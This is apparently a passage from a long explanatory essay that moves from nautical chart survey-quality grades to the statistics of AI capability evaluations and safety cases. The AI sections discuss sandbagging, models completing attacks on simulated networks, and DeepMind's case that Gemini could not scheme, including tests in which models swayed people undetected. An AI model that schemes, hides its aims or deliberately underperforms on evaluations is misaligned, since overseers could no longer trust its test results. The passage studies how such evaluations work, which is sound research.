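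The trend is welcome, but it does not mean that survey ships have covered more seabed. An office can change a U to a D by assessing data it already holds. Navigators then know that the data are poor, but the chart still omits any rocks that earlier surveys missed.

### What counts as mapped

Official statistics on mapping progress also depend on how "mapped" is defined. NOAA's *U.S. Bathymetry Coverage and Gap Analysis* divides American waters into square cells 100 metres on a side. A cell counts as mapped if it contains at least one publicly available sounding made since 1960. Cells with one or two soundings are "minimally mapped", and those with three or more are "better mapped".

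One sounding per 10,000 square metres is the density of the lead-line grid in the previous section, which had about a 0.1% chance of hitting a 12-foot boulder. A cell can therefore count as mapped under NOAA's definition even if it contains an undetected boulder. The definition is reasonable for planning where to survey next and getting the general shape of the seabed, but it would be a poor guide to whether a deep ship could safely cross.

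The definition can also make an area look less known than it is. It excludes soundings from before 1960, so water that has been on charts for a century may count as unmapped. For example, the 1939 survey off Cuttyhunk Island would not make any cell it crossed count as mapped.

By this measure, 44% of US waters were still unmapped in January 2026, according to NOAA's *U.S. continues to close mapping gaps on ocean, coastal, and Great Lakes* (2026). The share was 83% in the Great Lakes, 61% around Alaska and 15% off California, Oregon and Washington. Surveyors and other contributors added 70,700 square nautical miles in 2025, leaving about 1.73 million unmapped. At that pace, the country would finish in 24 years, around 2050, a decade after its 2040 target.

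Almost 44,000 of the square nautical miles added were around Hawaii and the remote Pacific islands, mostly in water deeper than 200 metres, where no ship will run aground. The new data have plenty of scientific and economic uses, but the national percentage does not measure progress in reducing the risk of groundings. The total area to be mapped also grew by about 8% in December 2023, when the United States declared the limits of its outer continental shelf.

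NOAA's online *Bathymetric Coverage Report* (2023) provides the detail that the headline figure leaves out. Users can draw an area or a route and see how much of it is covered by multibeam surveys, single-beam soundings or data from volunteers' vessels. For the sparser sources, the tool separates cells with one or two soundings from those with more. Where sources overlap in a cell, a single-beam or multibeam survey replaces volunteers' data, however many soundings the volunteers supplied.

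Neighbouring countries have not always agreed on what makes a survey adequate. IHO's *Proposal to Improve the Consistency and Documentation of C-55 Hydrographic Surveying Adequacy* (2024) reports that the United States judged its surveys by their year and the depth of the water, while Canada used ZOC categories and depth. As a result, their percentages of adequately surveyed water were not comparable, even in the charting regions they share. The two countries proposed a common method.

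### How mariners use the grades

On a ship's electronic chart, the ZOC layer appears as groups of stars, from six for A1 down to two for D. Four stars mean B, though a reader used to hotel ratings might take them for a recommendation.

The IHO's Data Quality Working Group surveyed more than 600 mariners around the world about this system. According to Hydro International's *Safe Navigation with Uncertain Hydrographic Data*, they did not understand the categories well, disliked the stars and could not make adequate decisions from them. The last complaint is the most serious, because better training could address the first and better graphics the second. An officer who understands what a C means still has to decide whether to take the ship across, and "depth anomalies may be expected" does not give the size or likelihood of the anomalies.

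Navigators also tend to switch the layer off once they are under way. The working group expected them to check data quality in detail when planning a route and perhaps to ignore it entirely at sea. That is sensible as long as the ship keeps to the plan. The *Queen Elizabeth 2* struck the rocks after its officers had departed from their planned route. Officers who do this are unlikely to see a warning in a layer that is switched off.

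The grades have another weakness, which mariners could not have fixed by paying attention. The Goodwin Sands are shifting sandbanks off Kent, in south-east England. Hydro International reports that the bank moved 1,500 metres between two surveys about 12 years apart, and sand exposed at low tide appeared where the water had been 20 metres deep. The chart was still graded A1 because the latest survey, finished in September 2009, was excellent.

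The bank had moved by about 2.4 metres a week on average. At that rate it would exceed A1's position tolerance in less than three weeks, and even the 500 metres allowed for C in about four years. The grade described the survey fairly but soon became misleading about the seabed.

Survey dates would have helped here, as they would have in 1992. S-57 can record them, but the ship's display does not show them on the chart, so users have to query the data to find them. The IHO says that offices rarely fill in the date. In this respect, the move from source diagrams to grades was a step backwards, because readers of a paper chart with a source diagram could at least see the year.

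The IHO now recommends reviewing grades every year. An office should lower a grade by one category for each scheduled resurvey it misses. With a four-year cycle, an A1 would become an A2 at the start of the fifth year and a B at the start of the ninth. Channels that silt up quickly can lose a category every two months. After an earthquake, typhoon or similar event, the affected area must be graded U until it is resurveyed.

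A four-year cycle would be too slow for the Goodwin Sands, because the bank could move nearly 500 metres before the first downgrade. An office would presumably resurvey such a place more often. The rule also works only if offices apply it. When the IHO gathered national practices in 2021 and 2022, Australia, Brazil, Denmark, Finland, France, India and Italy all reported that they did not downgrade data with time.

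### The replacement standard

The working group decided to drop the single grade. In the new chart standard, S-101, each area would have separate entries for the accuracy of its depths and positions, whether surveyors had searched the full seabed, and the smallest feature they could detect. Another entry would record whether they had measured the least depth of the features they found, which matters for wrecks found only with side-scan sonar. There would also be an entry for how the seabed changes, so that chart users would no longer assume a good survey of a moving bank stays accurate.

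Mariners would still have seen one overall indicator, but the ship's own system would have calculated it from the parts, and might eventually have included the tide and the ship's draught. The indicator could then suit the particular ship, which addressed the complaint about decisions. However, the calculation needed a formula that, according to Hydro International's article, nobody had yet invented.

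S-101 adopted only part of this plan. It kept the old categories and gave them numbers, from 1 for A1 to 5 for D, with 6 for unassessed data. Offices still give an overall grade, but they now also evaluate position, depth and coverage separately and record how the seabed changes over time. A new value, "oceanic", applies to water deeper than 200 metres that poses no threat to surface ships.

Keeping the composite grade was probably the practical choice, because offices had spent years assigning the old grades and could carry them over. The separate components still address Australia's complaint about category C, because a line of soundings from a passing ship and a thorough survey with poor positions may both be graded 4 but can have different entries for coverage.

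When an office converts an old chart to S-101, the entry for change over time defaults to "unlikely to change". The IHO asks offices to correct this where necessary, but if nobody does, a converted chart of the Goodwin Sands would describe the banks as stable, when the old chart gave no information about whether they move. A default of "not assessed" would have been safer, though it would have added another caveat that mariners would probably ignore.

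S-101 belongs to a family of standards called S-100, which also covers detailed depth surfaces, water levels and currents. The first S-100 specifications came into force in January 2026, according to the IHO's *The S-100 framework is now operational* (2026). In a New Zealand trial, the detailed depth surfaces improved users' understanding of the charted area in emergencies by 19%, based on surveys, observations and similar methods. The IHO gives no comparable result for the new quality entries. It also reports that some users are reluctant to adopt S-100 because they fear too much information. Their worry is reasonable, since over 600 mariners had trouble with a single grade.

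Few ships can use the new charts yet. In March 2026 no approved S-100 version of the chart system that large ships carry was on the market, and in June the navigation author David Burch still described electronic charts everywhere as based on S-57 (*Notes on S-100 and the Eventual S-101 ENC Display Standard*, 2026). Finland's transport agency scheduled the release of its first S-101 charts for 17 September (Moottori, *Ensimmäiset uusien standardien mukaiset digitaaliset navigointituotteet julkaistaan*, 2026). All systems newly installed from 2029 must be able to read S-100 data (Riviera, *S-100 will unlock the future of ship navigation*), but they will still read the old charts.

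## From failed tests to a claim of absence

GPT-5.6 Sol never broke through Zero Energy, the best defended of AISI's simulated company networks. Someone could cite that result to support at least five claims, some of which require assuming far more than others.

| Claim | Applied to GPT-5.6 Sol | How it could be false although every run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Not seen | Sol did not complete the attack in AISI's runs | The scoring was wrong |
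| Low rate | On networks like this one, Sol succeeds less than a stated share of the time | The runs were too few, or other networks differ |
| Not elicited | Nobody could get Sol to do it with a stated amount of effort | A better use of the same time and money would have worked |
| Not capable | Sol cannot break into a well-defended network | More effort or another approach would have worked |
| Safe | Releasing Sol will not lead to severe harm | Sol could contribute to harm in some other way |

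Only the claim in the top row is just a record of what happened. The claim about rates needs statistics, and the claim about effort needs an account of what the testers tried. The claim "not capable" needs an argument that other tasks, testers and methods would have given the same result.

A developer can argue that a system is safe without showing that it lacks a capability. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of argument. One, the inability argument, is that the system could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. The others are that the safeguards would stop it, or that the system could do it but reliably won't. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber abilities, so it had no inability argument and relied on safeguards and restricted access. Showing that a system lacks one dangerous capability also doesn't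 show that it is safe, since a model that cannot break into a network might still help someone make a biological weapon.

### What it means to lack a capability

A single failed test may have a mundane cause. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) gives as examples an unstable run, an ambiguous question, and a scoring program that misreads the answer. It therefore defines a capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar tasks.

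In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin draw on the philosophy of human abilities. They imagine a man named Kevin and ask whether he can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. A single answer doesn't show whether he can, because he might have guessed right, or answered wrong because the room was dark. Even a long run of right answers proves little if he has seen the same vases before and remembers their labels.

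On their account, a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". These conditions include the prompt and the software around the model. A model is "trying" if the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at the task. Trying in this sense does not require a mind, and testers can check for it by changing the input. Suppose a model gives 57 as the sum of 23 and 34. If it was adding, its answer should change when testers replace 23 with 24 and stay the same when they replace "+" with "plus".

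This definition makes it much easier to show that a model has a capability than to show that it lacks one. Let *R*(*B*) mean that the model reliably succeeds when it tries under conditions *B*. Then

the model has the capability if *R*(*B*) is true for at least one *B*;

the model lacks the capability if *R*(*B*) is false for every *B*.

Success under one set of conditions shows that a model has a capability, but after a failure there are always more conditions to try. Ten prompts, five sets of tools and four computing budgets make 200 combinations, so running each ten times would take 2,000 runs for a single task. No finite number of failures can prove that the capability is absent, because a system could behave differently on the tasks in the evaluation suite than on all others. Ruling that out requires some knowledge of how the system works.

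The condition about trying also affects how to count failures. Harding and Sharadin would have testers discard every output in which the model did not attempt the task. If a model refuses 70 requests out of 100 and fails at the other 30, only those 30 are evidence of inability. A reader who sees only a score of 0 out of 100 cannot tell how many of the failures were refusals.

It is also unclear how often a model must succeed to count as doing something "reliably". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training improves reasoning, sorts tasks by the model's chance of solving them with a fixed amount of computation. A task counts as impossible for that model if the chance is close to zero, and as a stable capability if the chance is above a chosen threshold. A dangerous ability can matter well before it reaches that threshold. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three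 of ten attempts, which few people would call reliable. But an attacker with a 30% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. Harding and Sharadin accept that for some harmful abilities, even one situation in which the model succeeds may be a concern.

A claim of absence should also specify what lacks the ability. A model behind a perfect content filter would never give a user dangerous instructions. Harding and Sharadin conclude that such a model keeps its general ability and lacks only the ability specific to that deployment. The general ability matters again if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter.

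A model's capability to do something is different from its propensity, or tendency, to do it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model may know how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon and still refrain. A test in which it refrains is therefore no evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

A workable definition for testing is that a system lacks a dangerous capability if it would not succeed often enough to matter under any conditions the relevant people could set up. Testers then have to specify who those people are and what success rate is too high.

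### The five premises

Developers can set out such reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and engineers are supposed to maintain a safety case from the start of development until they decommission the system.

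An argument from failed tests to a missing capability needs five premises:

1. The testers' list of threats is complete.
2. A system that fails the proxy tasks would also fail the real ones.
3. The testers' elicitation matched what a determined user would do.
4. The system did not deliberately underperform.
5. The result still holds after release.

Most of these assumptions come from *Declare and Justify*, by Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that companies' safety plans already rest on such assumptions, often without stating them. They treat deliberate underperformance as one of the ways elicitation can fail. They separately list seven assumptions for forecasts about future models, including that milder warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, with enough time to act. They want regulators to make developers publish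 and justify their assumptions, to have outside experts check the justifications, and to stop development where they are inadequate.

If each of the five premises has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To be 90% sure of all five, a developer would have to be about 98% sure of each. The premises are not actually independent, since a careless team would probably get several wrong at once. If a premise is false, the tests are no longer a good reason to think the system lacks the capability, though it may still lack it. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to the claims in a safety case, although their template treats every claim as either true or false.

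Elicitation, underperformance and later changes affect how well the testers measured at the points they chose. The list of threats and the choice of proxy tasks determine where those points are, so they are most like a surveyor's line spacing.

### Is the list of threats complete?

Testers can only test for threats that someone has thought of. *Declare and Justify* calls for a list that covers every route to harm, including those that an AI system might find but people would not. In a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genetic data. Such a model might identify biological threats that human experts miss.

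They think testers may be able to justify the premise when the worry is misuse, because testers then only have to think of everything that malicious people would think of. This is easier against amateurs than against a hostile state, which has its own experts and keeps its methods secret.

Goemans and colleagues, from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, keep their list of threats manageable partly by starting with the easiest attacks. If a model can't help with these, they argue, it is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. Each entry combines an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the model helps a person without technical skills to find or exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.

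The argument works only if the attacks that are easiest for people are also easiest for the model. Irregular's tests give some reason to doubt this, because Astra solved a larger share of the "Hard" challenges than of the "Medium" ones. The assumption is still reasonable for a model that fails everything by a wide margin, but it is much weaker for one with uneven abilities, which might fail a beginner's exercise and succeed at something harder.

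They also divide attacks into conventional and novel ones, which together cover every possible attack. Testers list the conventional attacks and test for them. For novel attacks, the developer monitors how people use the model after release, revises the safety case if something new turns up, and keeps a procedure ready for taking the model offline.

This division is complete only because "novel" covers whatever nobody listed. A chart-maker can cover the whole sea in the same way by marking part of it as unsurveyed. That is honest but gives no depths for the unsurveyed part, and monitoring likewise gives no evidence that the model is unable to carry out a novel attack. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in this part of the template: harm might occur before anyone notices the attack, nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its weights (the numbers that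 make up a trained model), and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. They describe uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the core challenge for safety cases of this kind.

A developer does not need a complete list of threats if it makes a smaller claim, such as "This model cannot carry out the following six attacks." A regulator would still have to ask about attacks that are not on the list.

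### Does failing the proxy mean failing the real task?

Goemans and colleagues describe a proxy task as one on which performance is correlated with the dangerous capability. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart set a stricter condition, which is that a system that cannot succeed at the proxy must also be unable to succeed at the dangerous task. Performance on a proxy can be correlated with the capability without the proxy meeting this condition.

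Suppose that 20 out of 100 models could carry out a real attack. Eighteen of the 20 pass the proxy task and two fail it. Of the other 80 models, ten pass and 70 fail. The proxy is a good predictor, but two of the 72 models that fail it could still carry out the attack. For a model picked at random, failing lowers the chance that it is dangerous from 20% to about 3%, which is useful evidence but well short of proof that the capability is absent.

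Nobody has figures like these, because nobody can let 100 models attack real infrastructure to see which succeed. Testers therefore have to defend their proxies indirectly. Goemans and colleagues suggest showing that the tasks resemble the steps of a real attack, consulting experts, and measuring how people of known skill perform on the same tasks. An apprentice's typical score might then serve as the threshold for danger. They warn that volunteers in a study may not be as determined as real attackers, and that a company eager to release a model could be tempted to choose tasks the model does badly on.

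Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In Harding and Sharadin's example, testing Kevin on vases from the Yuan dynasty shows something about his skill with Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough. One way to check validity is to see whether different tests of the same ability agree. Irregular's tests of Astra against hardened targets disagreed with those by OpenAI's experts.

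A proxy may also contain an obstacle that a real attacker would not face. In Cooling Tower, for example, an attacker who already had access to the industrial equipment could skip the office network where Mythos Preview got stuck.

Another problem arises when testers examine a bare model and draw conclusions about an agent, which is the same model connected to tools and given a stream of information. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, the two differ in their inputs, available actions, interactions with their surroundings, and internal processing. They are criticising questionnaires about a model's values and set capability tests aside, but the differences seem relevant to capability as well. A model that can't write a working attack in one reply might get there by running commands, reading the error messages and trying again.

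Barnett and Thiergart think testers could justify a proxy for misuse if they understood the threat as well as the attackers did. They see no clear way to justify one for a system acting on its own, because such a system might succeed by a route that no human would take and that requires none of the skills the proxy tests. Adding more proxies of the same kind does not answer this objection, since they could all miss the same route. The objection is much weaker against a test of a step that every route must include.

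### Can failed tests set a ceiling?

A system that completes a task is at least capable enough to do it. Barnett and Thiergart call this a lower bound in their companion paper, and they argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound. Their best evidence comes from CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests for finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in the tests, which are flaws that let a program write outside the memory set aside for it. With better supporting software from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

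They conclude that failure to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is missing. In their view, more thorough testing of the same kind would not solve the problem, because no one has a principled way to tell when elicitation has reached its limit. A system that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skill from material in its prompt.

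Goemans and colleagues defend inability as the simplest and best understood safety argument, and say that developers in 2024 mostly relied on it, explicitly or implicitly. They account for imperfect elicitation partly by setting conservative thresholds. If the threshold is low enough, a model that tests below it could improve somewhat after release without becoming dangerous.

The Naptime result shows how low such a threshold might have to be. The model scored 5% in the original test, so only a threshold at or below 5% would have triggered a warning, although the model could reach at least 14 times that score. Someone who had set the threshold at 20%, thinking this left a wide safety margin, would have declared the model incapable.

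Still, the same reasoning supports inability claims about weak models. If a model falls so far short that no known improvement in elicitation would close the gap, testers can fairly conclude that it can't do the task. Similarly, a surveyor who knows the steepest slope in an area can work out how much the depth could vary between soundings. But the testers' limit is less secure than one set by geology, because it is only the largest improvement anyone has seen so far.

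The two sides are also closer than they first appear. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse, testers need to know only the most that attackers could get out of a system, not its absolute ceiling. Testers can have an advantage over attackers because they may be able to retrain the model or use a version without safety training, while attackers have only the public product. The advantage disappears if someone publishes or steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations could meet this standard in principle but were extremely likely to fall short of it in 2024. Goemans and colleagues limit their template to models that help human attackers and leave systems acting on their own for later research. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which sketches an inability case built on a list of capability "red lines", does not claim that such a case would be sound even for near-term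 systems.

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote the template for a model that might be unable to raise a novice hacker to the level of an apprentice. Since then, the leading models, Mythos Preview and the Astra models, have completed whole attacks on simulated company networks, so nobody could now make a credible inability case for them at the template's threshold.

Developers can still make an inability argument at a higher threshold, as OpenAI implicitly did when it rated Sol below Critical, but the margin shrinks with each new model. When OpenAI paused some of its internal work with Astra, it treated the lack of a convincing inability argument as a reason for caution. This was a milder version of what Barnett and Thiergart had recommended.

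### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability case about a different danger, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm within the company by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some grasp of what it is and of its circumstances, so lacking either would make it safe in this respect. DeepMind offered evidence that the model lacked both, from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

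*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders, led by Stephen Barrett, examined the safety case. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, and they had little contact with DeepMind. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's natural bias.

The reviewers doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a trading firm, Knight Capital, lost more than $460 million after a software error flooded the market with orders for 45 minutes. Nobody had to hide anything in either case. The examples count against DeepMind's headline claim, that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about scheming, which the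 rest of the paper argues for. Knight Capital's loss was also well below the $1 billion that the reviewers chose as the financial threshold for severe harm.

The reviewers' criticism of the tests is stronger. They counted about three distinct tests of situational awareness among the eleven, because nine were essentially the same and checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task. Of the other two, one involved a broken tool and the other information in log files.

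The difference between eleven tests and three is large. Suppose that each test has an even chance of revealing situational awareness in a model that has it. If the tests are independent, all eleven would miss it about once in 2,000 times, and three would miss it about once in eight. Nine similar tests mostly confirm the result on one kind of task. Counting them as one test is probably still too harsh, because variations on a task add some information, so the strength of the evidence lies somewhere between the two figures.

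The tests also left out parts of the ability as DeepMind had defined it. The definition included knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts, and seeking new information. The reviewers found that the suite mainly tested one narrow way of using such facts, on a Linux computer and mostly in a single session. A system in everyday use might acquire the relevant facts gradually, from its instructions, memory or earlier work.

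The reviewers thought that two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. A third was a long strategic task, which a model could fail through poor planning as easily as through a lack of stealth. The reviewers describe the remaining two as weak evidence about stealth in one appendix, but as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in another. In one of these two, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56% of the time without being detected, although the reviewers say this measures persuasion more than stealth.

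To weigh the results, the reviewers asked how much more likely the failures would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for saying that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for saying that it lacked them in any form that would matter in deployment. They gave no numerical estimates, because the tests overlapped and the probabilities would have been highly subjective. They pointed out that a model might fail a situational awareness test because it did not understand its situation, or because it understood but did not act. Harding and Sharadin's rule about discarding non-attempts would exclude the second kind of failure, but a tester who sees only the score cannot tell the two apart.

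DeepMind had raised many of these objections itself. It acknowledged that the tests might be too hard or too specific, that its human results for comparison were few and noisy, and that poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance could make a failure misleading. It also noted that companies might supervise AI systems less closely than they supervise people. In the abstract, DeepMind called the models "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, which is more cautious than the headline claim, and it extended the conclusion only to immediate successors within four months. It published the tests so that others could use them. The reviewers praise the clear argument and thoughtful evaluations, and say the shortcomings they found are typical of the field.

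The reviewers reply that a developer who lists a weakness must either fix it or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. That is fair if the paper was meant to justify deploying the model, but it is a lot to ask of research that proposes a method. The reviewers could not tell which DeepMind intended. The public summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety testing cites the paper, which suggests that it was more than an academic exercise, but DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The paper holds up fairly well as research, because it stated enough of its assumptions for outsiders to find the weak ones. To justify deployment, it needed either more varied tests or a narrower claim, such as that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably do these particular things, with these tools, mostly in single sessions.

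## What a clean result proves about the rate of a behaviour

Of the five claims that someone might base on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, statistics can most directly support the claim of a low success rate. The calculation is simple if the trials are independent and the testers know how likely they were to pick each kind of task. A factory can meet both conditions by testing randomly chosen bolts, but AI testers rarely can. The ideal case still shows the most that a clean result could prove.

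### The rule of three

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in a share *p* of trials. It avoids the behaviour in any one trial with probability 1 − *p*, so over *n* independent trials

chance of a clean result = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1%, the chance of 100 clean trials in a row is 37%, and the chance of 299 is just under 5%. Testers who see 299 clean trials can therefore reject a rate of 1%, or any higher rate, at the usual 95% confidence. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves open, set the formula equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

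*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

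| Clean trials | Highest rate left open | Occurrences at that rate in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26 million |
| 299 | 1% | 1 million |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 299,572 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| About 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

If all ten of Mythos Preview's attempts at The Last Ones had failed, a success rate of 26% would still have been possible.

Almost 300,000 clean trials do not rule out a rate of 1,000 occurrences in 100 million uses. That rate might be acceptable for rude answers but intolerable for working instructions for a weapon. To bring the upper bound down to one expected occurrence, a developer needs about three times as many clean trials as there will be uses, which is impossible for a popular product.

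The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may be zero. The 95% refers to the method. A system with a rate above the bound would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The probability that this system's rate is below the bound also depends on how likely high rates were before the test.

### Updating on a clean result

Bayes's rule combines the earlier probability with the result. It uses odds, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and a probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1:

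odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the result if the hazard is present, divided by its chance if the hazard is absent. A 1939-style survey has a 2% chance of touching any one 12-foot boulder. A clean result is better evidence against a field of 16 such boulders than against a single one, because the survey would miss all 16 only 71% of the time. A surveyor who initially thought such a field was 50% likely should lower that to about 42%. With lines 62.5 metres apart, the chance of missing every boulder falls to about 10%, and a clean result lowers the probability of a field from 50% to 9%. But a surveyor who knew that a glacier had crossed the area might start at 90%, and would still be at 47% after a clean result from the closer survey.

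The same calculation applies to AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful requests. Suppose a tester initially thinks a model is equally likely to comply with 1% of such requests or with none. After a clean result, the probability of the 1% rate falls from 50% to about 0.5%. If the tester instead compares a rate of 0.1% with zero, the probability of the 0.1% rate falls only to 37%. For a rate of 0.01%, it falls to 49%.

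Testers who try to avoid the question by choosing a neutral starting point have several to choose from. A common one treats all rates between 0 and 100% as equally likely, and after 520 clean trials it gives an expected rate of 0.19%. Another, the Jeffreys prior, gives half that. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, advise analysts to use the information they have and warn that deliberately cautious figures can backfire in later calculations.

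A clean result can make a system look worse than one that failed. Suppose an older model failed once in 1,000 trials, for an estimated rate of 0.1%, and a newer one had no failures in 100 trials, for an upper bound of 3%. The newer model looks 30 times worse, but only because its figure is a worst case and the older model's is an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing the two, and adds that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic.

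### The evidential ceiling

Safety reports often claim that a new model produces harmful answers half as often as an old one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how well a clean result can tell two such rates apart. The likelihood ratio is

[(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]ⁿ.

Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which any one result could shift the odds within a given testing budget. When the aim is to show safety, the most favourable result is zero failures, so the formula gives the ceiling directly. The table applies the formula to 520 prompts, for a tester who initially gives each of the two rates a 50% probability.

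| Rates compared | Probability of the higher rate after no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 37% | 54% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

A clean result on 520 prompts barely distinguishes a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. Testers would expect an average of about 0.5 failures at the higher rate and 0.25 at the lower, so seeing none would be unsurprising at either rate.

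Comparing failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, Kaur finds that a clean result outweighs a single observed failure, carrying 1.4 times as much evidence on a logarithmic scale. The algebra is correct, but "outweighs" is misleading because both results support the lower rate, not opposite conclusions. In 520 prompts, a model with a 1% rate should fail about five times and one with a 0.5% rate two or three times, so even a single failure favours the lower rate. A clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the higher rate, still twice the lower, is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Kaur mentions in the body of the paper that a failure can favour either rate, but the abstract omits this, and a hurried reader might conclude from it that a clean benchmark can cancel out a known failure.

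Kaur also writes that a clean result, however many trials it covers, is almost no evidence about whether a model could produce the harmful output at all. This holds only if a capable model would produce it much less than once in *n* trials. If a capable model would produce it 1% of the time, 520 clean trials would be strong evidence that the tested model is not capable.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, a regulator should want the odds that the model is unsafe to be below 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, reaching that threshold takes 915 clean trials if an unsafe model fails 1% of the time and a safe one 0.5%, and 92,097 if the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%. If the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the safe rate is half that, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds.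 Kaur concludes that for harms that rare, the field should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

Kaur then compares eight published evaluation suites with these requirements. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% rate. None has an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% between two models, which would take about 3,700 prompts per model. Their chances range from 15% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. AdvBench has a 23% chance.

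This audit is a calculation from the size of each suite and harm rates that Kaur assumed. The smallest and largest suites are not designed to elicit harm, since XSTest's 250 prompts test whether a model refuses harmless requests and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The abstract describes current benchmarks as several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic harms, but "two to three orders of magnitude" would be more accurate. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, AdvBench would have to be almost 600 times larger and SafetyBench about 140 times.

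A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones can provide more evidence than a larger test. Suppose a team of experts could get harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts provide in the 0.1% case. A team that succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model learns nothing from a failure. Testers can estimate their success rate against dangerous models with a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. Kaur says that developers routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them. An attack campaign of a hundred prompts still counts as a single trial, because the experts choose each prompt based on the last answer.

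Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security vendor, and an argument for skilled attacks over bigger benchmarks suits its business. Anyone can check the algebra, but the 90% and 10% are invented for illustration, and the advantage of a real campaign could be much smaller.

### A formal test for negative claims

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, test claims of absence statistically. The testers choose a threshold, such as a 1% success rate, and assume that the model's true rate is at least that high. They reject the assumption only if a model at the threshold would succeed as rarely as the tested model did less than 5% of the time. When there are no successes, this is the calculation behind the rule of three, which *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) also sets out, so a 1% threshold again takes 299 clean trials.

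Such a test can fail a harmless model. If the true rate is 0.1%, well below the threshold, the model still has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials, and one success blocks the claim. The test's power, its chance of supporting a true claim, is therefore 74%. If the testers instead run 473 trials and allow one success, the risk of a false claim stays below 5% and the power rises to 92%.

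Testers can use fewer trials with a sequential test, which updates the likelihood ratio after every trial and stops once it is high or low enough. Such a test could stop after about 320 clean trials if it is designed to tell a 0.1% rate from a 1% rate with a 5% chance of a false claim and 90% power. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that when the capability is absent, sequential tests use up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test of the same power. No valid test at the 5% level can rule out a 1% rate in fewer than 299 trials, because a model with that rate would produce a shorter run of clean trials more than 5% of the time.

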